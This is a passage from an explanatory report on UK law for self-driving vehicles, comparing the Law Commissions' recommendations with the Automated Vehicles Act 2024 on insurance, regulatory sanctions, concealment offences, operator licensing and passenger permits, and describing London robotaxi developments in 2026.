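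Once it has paid the cyclist, the insurer can claim against anyone else who is liable, including the manufacturer. Product liability law is poorly suited to such claims. It is unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements a European directive from 1985, covers software sent over the air. It may also be hard to prove that an opaque algorithm was defective. The Law Commissions expected insurers and manufacturers to settle most disputes themselves, and recommended a review of product liability law for all products rather than a special rule for cars.

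Another gap would leave the cyclist without compensation if the car were uninsured. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays the victims of uninsured drivers, can pay only when there is a claim against a driver. In Recommendation 72, the Law Commissions asked the government to close this gap before it authorised any vehicles, and every consultee who responded agreed.

### Keeping the evidence

Insurers normally rely on what the driver tells them, but a user who was reading email while the car drove itself may not have seen what happened. Insurers will need data showing where the car was and whether the self-driving feature was engaged. Under the guidelines in UN Regulation 157, a car needs the capacity to store such data for only about six months before overwriting them. The Law Commissions considered requiring victims to report accidents within a set period, such as six months, but lawyers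 and claimant groups objected that people may have good reasons for delay.

The Law Commissions then proposed storing the data for three years, the usual time limit for bringing a claim. Half of the consultees agreed, and the rest thought this either too long or too short. The final recommendation was 39 months, three months more than the usual limit. This would protect most adult claimants but not all children. A cyclist injured at the age of ten in England can bring a claim until the age of 21, more than seven years after the company could have deleted the data.

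The 2024 Act's section on data collection lets ministers require companies to collect data and share them with insurers, provided that they specify the purpose, but it sets no storage period. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the 2024 Act as building on the insurer's role under the 2018 Act. That role was still theoretical in June 2026, because ministers had listed no vehicles under the 2018 Act.

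### How the case reaches the regulator

A camera at the junction photographs the car, and the police write to its registered keeper. The keeper replies with data showing that the car was driving itself, and the police pass the case to the in-use regulator. The Law Commissions expected most cases to arrive this way, from the police and councils. They did not expect companies to report many infractions themselves, because a car that has missed a change in the speed limit will not detect that it is speeding.

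Of 71 consultees, 53 wanted the regulator to investigate every traffic infraction, including those that endanger nobody. The bus company FirstGroup pointed out that a car straying into a bus lane could delay 100 people. Small infractions can also reveal a fault before it hurts someone, since a car that runs a red light at an empty junction may hit a cyclist at the next one.

The regulator would first ask how and why the car ran the light, rather than simply sending the company the £130 fine that a human driver might receive. If the company did not co-operate, the regulator could apply for a search warrant. It needs this power because police warrants depend on a suspected offence, and there may have been no offence if the car was driving itself.

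Recommendation 24 lists the sanctions:

- informal and formal warnings
- civil penalties, up to a maximum set by ministers
- redress orders, for example to compensate bus passengers delayed by cars in bus lanes
- compliance orders, which require the company to fix the problem
- suspension of authorisation
- a recommendation to the authorisation authority to withdraw authorisation
- a recommendation to attend a restorative conference, at which the company's managers might meet the cyclist and explain what they have changed

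The Law Commissions expected regulators to start with co-operation and to keep suspension and withdrawal for serious breaches or companies that ignored compliance orders. The developer Five AI warned that a technical fix dictated by a regulator could break something else. The Law Commissions therefore wanted compliance orders on technical faults to specify the result and leave the method to the company.

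The 2024 Act provides for compliance notices, redress notices and monetary penalties, and ministers may link the maximum penalty to turnover. It does not list restorative conferences as a sanction. Compliance notices may specify a result, but do not have to. The Act also lets ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation over a single traffic infraction. A minister is unlikely to take a whole fleet off the road because one car ran a red light, and the company could appeal, but the threat gives the regulator considerable leverage in negotiating a fix.

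Suspension could also deprive owners who had done nothing wrong of a feature they had paid for. Anyone who used the feature after the suspension would count as an ordinary driver, unless they could not reasonably have known about the change. The Law Commissions did not want the in-use regulator to handle consumers' complaints about this, because they thought it should concentrate on safety.

### One regulator or two

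Consultees disagreed about whether the body that authorised the car should also investigate it. Of the 63 who answered, 29 wanted separate bodies and 15 wanted a single one. One argument for separation was that a regulator might be reluctant to admit it had missed a fault in a car it had authorised. The National Engineering Policy Centre also worried about commercial pressures on approval bodies. The Bar Council favoured a single body because Britain had few specialists in the field and problems could be missed when two agencies shared the work. The Law Commissions saw advantages in keeping the existing separation at first but left the decision to the Secretary of State.

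The 2024 Act gives both sets of powers to the Secretary of State, so the in-use regulator does not need a formal power to recommend withdrawal to another authority. Ministers can still divide the work between agencies, but the Act does not require it.

The same minister must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish the annual report. The Law Commissions wanted the regulator to use both "lagging" measures, such as injuries, and "leading" measures, such as infractions that harmed nobody. Leading measures matter most in the early years, when there will be few crashes.

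Some infractions will raise questions about the road rules themselves, so the Law Commissions recommended a forum where developers, regulators and the public could discuss how those rules should apply to automated vehicles. Mobileye, a driving-technology company, thought the state could eventually write a precise digital highway code, based on Mobileye's own safety model. The Law Commissions doubted that anyone could write a rule for every situation in advance.

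### Do companies get off lightly?

A human driver who ran the light and badly injured the cyclist could go to prison, while a company whose software did the same might receive a compliance notice and a penalty. The Law Commissions acknowledged the risk of a "radical asymmetry" between companies and human drivers. A wealthy company might also treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

They replied that a no-blame culture would prevent more crashes. Punishing one driver does little to change how others drive, whereas correcting a software fault can stop every car in the fleet from repeating it. Companies are more likely to reveal faults if this does not lead straight to prosecution. Wayve, a British developer, supported graduated sanctions that encouraged the industry to learn from its mistakes.

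The Law Commissions also wanted an independent unit to investigate the most serious or complex collisions without assigning blame, as specialist branches already do for aircraft, trains and ships. Of 82 consultees, 67 agreed. The 2024 Act creates inspectors for this purpose. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first, even if that person is a suspect. Their reports may contain findings from which readers could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on who was to blame. However, the Secretary of State both appoints the inspectors, who are civil servants, and authorises the vehicles, which could make it awkward for the inspectors to conclude that an authorisation was a mistake.

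The learning argument is persuasive for faults that a careful company could not have foreseen. It is weaker for a company that was honest with the regulator but careless in its engineering. Such a company could still be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter or under health and safety law. However, the Law Commissions found gaps in the existing offences, particularly where nobody dies. In those cases, deterrence would depend heavily on the maximum penalty, which the Act leaves to regulations.

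### When the company hid the fault

But if the company's own tests had shown its cameras misreading red lights in low sun, and it had left those results out of its safety case, the no-blame approach would no longer protect it. Regulators get most of their information about a system from companies, so the Law Commissions wanted dishonesty to remain a crime.

The Law Commissions' third consultation paper described four offences. Offence A covered false, misleading or missing safety information in an application for authorisation, and Offence B covered the same failures in a reply to a regulator's request. Offence C extended liability to senior managers, and Offence D was an aggravated form for cases linked to death or serious injury. Two-thirds of the 73 consultees who answered supported the policy. Oxbotica, a British developer, opposed it outright as impracticable, while the Society of Motor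 Manufacturers and Traders wanted criminal liability only for extreme behaviour.

Developers also pointed out that a finance director might know nothing about safety, while the engineer who knew most about it might not be a manager. The Law Commissions accepted that the offences should reach the senior staff who actually managed safety. Recommendation 65 expanded the offences to six, A to F, which also apply to NUIC operators.

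The 2024 Act arranges the offences differently:

| Section | Who commits the offence | What they must have done | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24(1) and (3) | An ASDE, an operator or an applicant for either role | Gave false or misleading safety information, or failed to give information that the law required | 5 years |
| 24(4) | Anyone | Destroyed, hid or altered such information to keep it from the regulator | 5 years |
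| 25 | Anyone who committed an offence under section 24 | Concealed a heightened risk of a kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone | 14 years |
| 26 | The individual named as responsible for the information | Held that role when the company committed the offence | 5 years |
| 27 | A senior manager | Consented to or connived in the company's offence | 5 years |

A company has a defence under section 24(1) or (3) if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The industry wanted prosecutors to have to disprove this defence once a company had raised it, as they do under medicines law. The Law Commissions refused because only the company can show what precautions it took. The individual named under section 26 has a similar defence but must prove it separately, so that person could be guilty even if the company was not.

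The aggravated offence could apply to the cyclist's case. Prosecutors would have to show that the missing test results would have revealed a greater risk of cars running red lights, and that a car running a red light seriously injured someone. They would not have to show that the regulator would have refused authorisation had it seen them. The company could defend itself against the aggravated charge by proving that its concealment no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for instance because it had since replaced the cameras. If the cyclist suffered only bruises, the five-year maximum would apply.

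A company might discover a fault only after its car is authorised. The law firms Burges Salmon and BLM wanted a continuing duty to disclose such discoveries, while Mobileye feared that companies would be judged in hindsight. The Law Commissions decided against a general duty because it is hard to say when a suspicion becomes knowledge. They expected the regulator to ask companies regularly whether they knew of any other safety concerns, so that a dishonest answer would be an offence. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information that authorisation requirements oblige a company to provide, so ministers could use those requirements to create a standing duty to report new faults.

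## Running vehicles with nobody in charge on board

A user-in-charge on board a self-driving car can move it if it stops in a bad place, exchange details after a crash and pay tolls. A vehicle that carries only passengers, or nobody at all, still needs someone to do these jobs. The ASDE is responsible for how the vehicle drives, but it may have sold the vehicle to another company and have no staff on duty when a fallen tree blocks the road. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a licensed NUIC operator to oversee every such vehicle on a road or other public place.

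Recommendation 50 would make it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or user-in-charge unless it has a feature authorised for that purpose and a licensed operator oversees it. Mere passengers would not commit the offence, but the vehicle's owner could. The Law Commissions refused to exempt trials, because a developer testing an unauthorised vehicle can put a safety driver in the car or have one monitor it remotely.

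### Remote assistance and remote driving

Most operators would oversee their vehicles from a remote operations centre. SAE International gives two examples of what the staff might do. If a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, a remote assistant can give it a new path around them. If it stops for an object in its lane, the assistant can see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still carries out the manoeuvre and must itself check whether the path is safe.

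Staff who have to watch the road continuously are driving the vehicle remotely. The Law Commissions left remote driving outside their scheme and acknowledged that this was a potential gap. They understood it to be legal already, even from abroad, where British authorities would struggle to enforce the law. They urged the Department for Transport to consider extending operator licensing to remote driving. If an authorised feature did most of the driving and a remote driver took over in a few places, the operator could still get a licence, provided it explained how this would be safe.

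Remote assistants can also cause harm, for example by mistaking a bag of concrete for an empty bag. They may have to decide when a vehicle should break a rule. Of 124 consultees, 70 thought automated vehicles should be able to mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, and several wanted a human to approve it first.

Remote operators' working conditions make good judgement harder. Distances are difficult to judge on flat screens, operators report boredom and motion sickness, and a varying time lag can be worse than a constant one. A flash flood or a protest can also stop many vehicles at once, so the organisations running them would need enough staff for these peaks in demand.

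German law requires each "technical supervisor" to be a qualified engineer or technician. The Law Commissions preferred to regulate the organisation, because safety may depend less on individual skill than on investment in connections and equipment. They also rejected new criminal offences for assistants, because these could shift the blame from the company to overworked staff. The drawback is that regulators would at first have to judge each operator's training without a minimum qualification as a common benchmark.

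### Why the licence covers every kind of vehicle

The Law Commissions' earlier plan covered only passenger services and would have left private owners to insure, maintain and oversee their own vehicles. Consultees found its categories too complex and doubted that private individuals could manage cybersecurity and software updates. The plan also left out freight, and the Covid-19 pandemic later increased interest in driverless deliveries.

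Of the 74 consultees who answered, 58 supported a single licence for all operators. Every operator would have basic safety duties, and passenger services would have further ones. The Law Commissions thought freight would also need its own rules, for instance on automated loading and coupling trailers, but they had not consulted on them.

### Applying for an operator licence

Like an ASDE, an applicant must be of good repute and have appropriate financial standing. Under bus and lorry licensing, a company can lose its good repute through serious convictions or by letting an unlicensed business operate under its licence. Financial standing means being able to maintain vehicles and control centres, make improvements and pay penalties. Small fleets would need less money. The applicant must also be professionally competent and run its operation from a centre in Great Britain, so that regulators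 can inspect the centre and enforce the licence.

Bus companies show professional competence through a transport manager, who has usually passed a written exam. No such exam exists for automated vehicles, and one person is unlikely to have all the necessary skills. Recommendation 53 would instead require a documented safety management system that sets out every safety-related role and the competence each one needs.

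The applicant must also submit a safety case. Under Recommendation 54 it covers:

- oversight, including connectivity, equipment, staff training and rest breaks
- incidents, including how staff will talk to passengers, other road users and the emergency services, and remove a vehicle that blocks the road
- maintenance, software updates and cybersecurity
- data management
- any reliance on remote driving
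- ways to learn from mistakes, including links with councils, highway authorities and the police

The regulator would write the operator's responsibilities into its licence, which would initially last five years. This would let regulators revise the conditions as they learned more, while giving operators time to earn back their investment. Authorisation would have no time limit, because people who buy a vehicle need to rely on it. Regulators could inspect operations centres, demand information and impose the same sanctions on operators as on an ASDE, up to withdrawal of the licence.

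Consultees disagreed about who should run the scheme. Of 50 who answered, 17 favoured the Traffic Commissioners, who already license bus and lorry operators. Wayve questioned whether they had the technical expertise. The Law Commissions recommended giving the job to the Secretary of State, who could delegate it.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail of operator licensing to regulations. It sets the objective that operators should have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, and should be reputable, financially sound and competent. Its sections on licensing do not mention a safety case, a five-year term or a centre in Great Britain. If the regulations do not require a centre in Great Britain, a company could try to run British vehicles from abroad, which the Law Commissions wanted to prevent.

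### Four models of operation

The Law Commissions designed the licence around four models, which can overlap. In the first, one organisation is both ASDE and operator. The Commissions expected this to be common at first for passenger services, where the risks are high and the two roles need close co-ordination. In the second, a separate operator buys or leases the vehicles, such as slow delivery pods that share paths with pedestrians.

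In the third model, an operator oversees vehicles for private owners. Mobileye wanted owning one of these vehicles to be much like owning any other, with owners arranging their own insurance. The Law Commissions were more cautious because the vehicles are likely to appeal to people who cannot drive due to age or disability, and who may not be well placed to take on technical duties. They suggested that operators might handle updates and maintenance checks at first, and that this could be relaxed later.

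In the fourth model, a vehicle drives itself without a user-in-charge only in a particular place, such as a car park with automated valet parking. If the public cannot enter the car park, the scheme does not apply. In a public car park, where children and pets get out of cars, a licensed operator would have to oversee the parking, remotely or with staff on site. The user would still be responsible for insurance and roadworthiness.

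### One company or three

Suppose one robotaxi cuts across a cyclist's path at a junction, and another stops in a flooded street and blocks a bus route for an hour. The table shows who would apply for what, and who would answer to the regulator, if one company did everything or three companies shared the work. In the three-company case, the software developer has chosen to be the ASDE.

| | One robotaxi company | Manufacturer, software developer and fleet operator |
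|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company | The manufacturer for the unfinished vehicle, the developer for the finished one |
| Authorisation | The company submits a joint safety case | The developer submits a safety case, with written specifications for oversight and maintenance |
| Operator licence | The joint safety case covers it | The fleet operator submits its own safety case, showing how it will meet the specifications |
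| Driving error | The company | The developer |
| Stranded car | The company | Usually the fleet operator |

If one company both developed the vehicle and ran the control room, the authorisation authority would assess a joint safety case, then authorise the vehicle and grant the operator licence together. If the company's cars blocked a road after a flood, the in-use regulator could order it to prevent this without deciding whether the software or the control room was at fault. The company might change the software or employ more assistants.

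If three companies were involved, the developer would be responsible for the driving error even if one of the manufacturer's components had failed, because the ASDE is responsible for the whole vehicle. It would then have to claim its losses from the manufacturer. The fleet operator would be responsible for the stranded car if its staff had ignored an alert or been slow to send a recovery truck, since its licence could include a duty not to impede traffic. But if the car had sent no alert, the developer might be at fault. They could also disagree about a failed software update, which the developer might blame on the installation and the operator on the update itself.

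The Uniform Law Commission in the United States avoided such disputes by proposing a single "Automated Driving Provider" for both roles. The Law Commissions thought this would give a few large developers a monopoly and raise prices. Most consultees agreed that the roles should be separable, though several warned of gaps and duplication. Much will depend on the ASDE's specifications. If they state how quickly an assistant must respond to an alert, for example, it should be fairly easy to tell whether the operator failed to meet that requirement.

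### The interim passenger permit

The laws on taxis, private hire vehicles (which passengers must book in advance) and buses were written for vehicles with human drivers. Without a driver, some passenger services might be unlawful and others might need no licence. The Law Commissions also worried that, with 316 taxi and private hire licensing authorities in England and Wales, a company could get a licence from one with low standards and then operate elsewhere.

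Under Recommendation 61, ministers could grant an interim permit exempting a service from taxi, private hire and public service vehicle law as long as it kept to the permit's conditions. The service could charge fares. The Law Commissions suggested that permits last no more than three years, with no automatic right of renewal, because they thought it too early for permanent rules. Nobody yet knew how best to protect passengers from one another without a driver, operate the doors of a busy bus safely or stop empty vehicles adding to congestion. The Law Commissions favoured charging by the mile to control congestion, but made no recommendation because road pricing raised much wider questions.

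Disabled people could gain a great deal from cheaper services. In 2019, adults in England with mobility difficulties made an average of 21 trips by taxi or private hire vehicle, compared with 11 for the general population. But many rely on the driver to help them from their door into the car. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a statutory accessibility advisory panel, with members from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, industry and groups representing disabled and older people.

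Ministers could grant a permit only if the panel thought the service would add to knowledge of how to serve disabled and older passengers by involving them in its design. Each permit holder would publish a yearly report on how it had safeguarded passengers and met the needs of disabled and older people. In the longer term, the Secretary of State would set national accessibility standards.

A service like a taxi or private hire vehicle would need consent from the licensing authority in every area where it operated. A bus-like service would need consent from the local transport authority in areas with franchising, where a public body sets routes and fares. Every applicant would also have to consult road authorities and the emergency services.

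The 2024 Act keeps the exemption and the local consents but drops the word "interim". It gives local bodies only six weeks to answer a formal request for consent, and treats them as having consented if they miss the deadline or refuse without written reasons. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

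The Act is weaker on accessibility. Ministers must consider whether a permit would improve understanding of older and disabled passengers' needs, but they do not need a panel's agreement. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* announced an accessibility panel, but it is advisory and has no statutory basis. The Act requires permit holders to publish reports but does not specify how often.

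### Does local consent slow deployment?

Local authorities know where waiting cars would block buses and which streets are already congested. Requiring each authority's consent for services in its area also prevents a company from using one lenient authority's approval to operate across the country. Without this requirement, ministers could impose a service on a city that would then have to deal with the traffic.

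A single authority can stop a service by refusing consent. According to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a refusal ends the application and the law provides no specific right of appeal. The authority can only answer yes or no, so any negotiation has to happen before the formal request, when there is no time limit. An operator that wants to add vehicles later must get consent again.

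In London, Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and private hire vehicles, decides whether to give consent. The trade association techUK (2026) predicted in July that self-driving passenger services would arrive in London that year, pending TfL's approval of pilot applications. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had caused delays by not producing the guidelines companies needed. The Londoner's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) disputes that simple account, citing technical problems, infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall.

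TfL's consent cannot have been the only obstacle, because a vehicle must also pass a national safety assessment before it can carry passengers without a driver. The complaint about missing guidelines is still fair. Requiring local authorities to publish their criteria by a set date would reduce the uncertainty without taking away their right to refuse.

### Permits and robotaxis in 2026

The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but London's first commercial service did not use it. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars that TfL had licensed as private hire vehicles. Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that this licensing requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car. At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of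 the permit process. The service started with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

To run a pilot without a driver, a company needs the Vehicle Certification Agency to assess its vehicle for listing under the 2018 Act. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency assesses the service, inspects the vehicles and asks for local consent. Until operator licensing begins, the permit holder and its partners have to update software, maintain the vehicles and respond to problems. The police and councils deal with traffic offences as usual, for instance by sending a penalty notice to the registered keeper. The pilot permit therefore covers some of what the Law Commissions had intended the operator licence to cover.

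The London Assembly Transport Committee objects to this division of power in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026). TfL licenses taxis and private hire vehicles itself, but for automated services it can only give or refuse consent to a government permit. The committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. At the time, TfL had still not said when it would publish its guidance. EconoTimes reports in *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) that the committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also seeking more powers.

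The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. It found that the cars on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and it heard no convincing plans for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. These findings support the Law Commissions' decision to make accessibility and safeguarding central to the permit. They give less reason to move the permit power to TfL, since national officials could impose the same conditions. Congestion is a stronger reason, because it depends on the number of vehicles and varies from street to street. However, TfL controls London's bus network, which may compete with robotaxis for passengers.

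In late November, DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* was still inviting applications for pilots without a safety driver, and no permit had been publicly reported by early December. Operator licensing is not in force. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*, the government planned to consult again on the regulatory framework in the second half of 2026. It intends to have the regulations in place from the second half of 2027, and then expects to bar licensed operators from carrying passengers without a permit, as the Law Commissions proposed in Recommendation 62.
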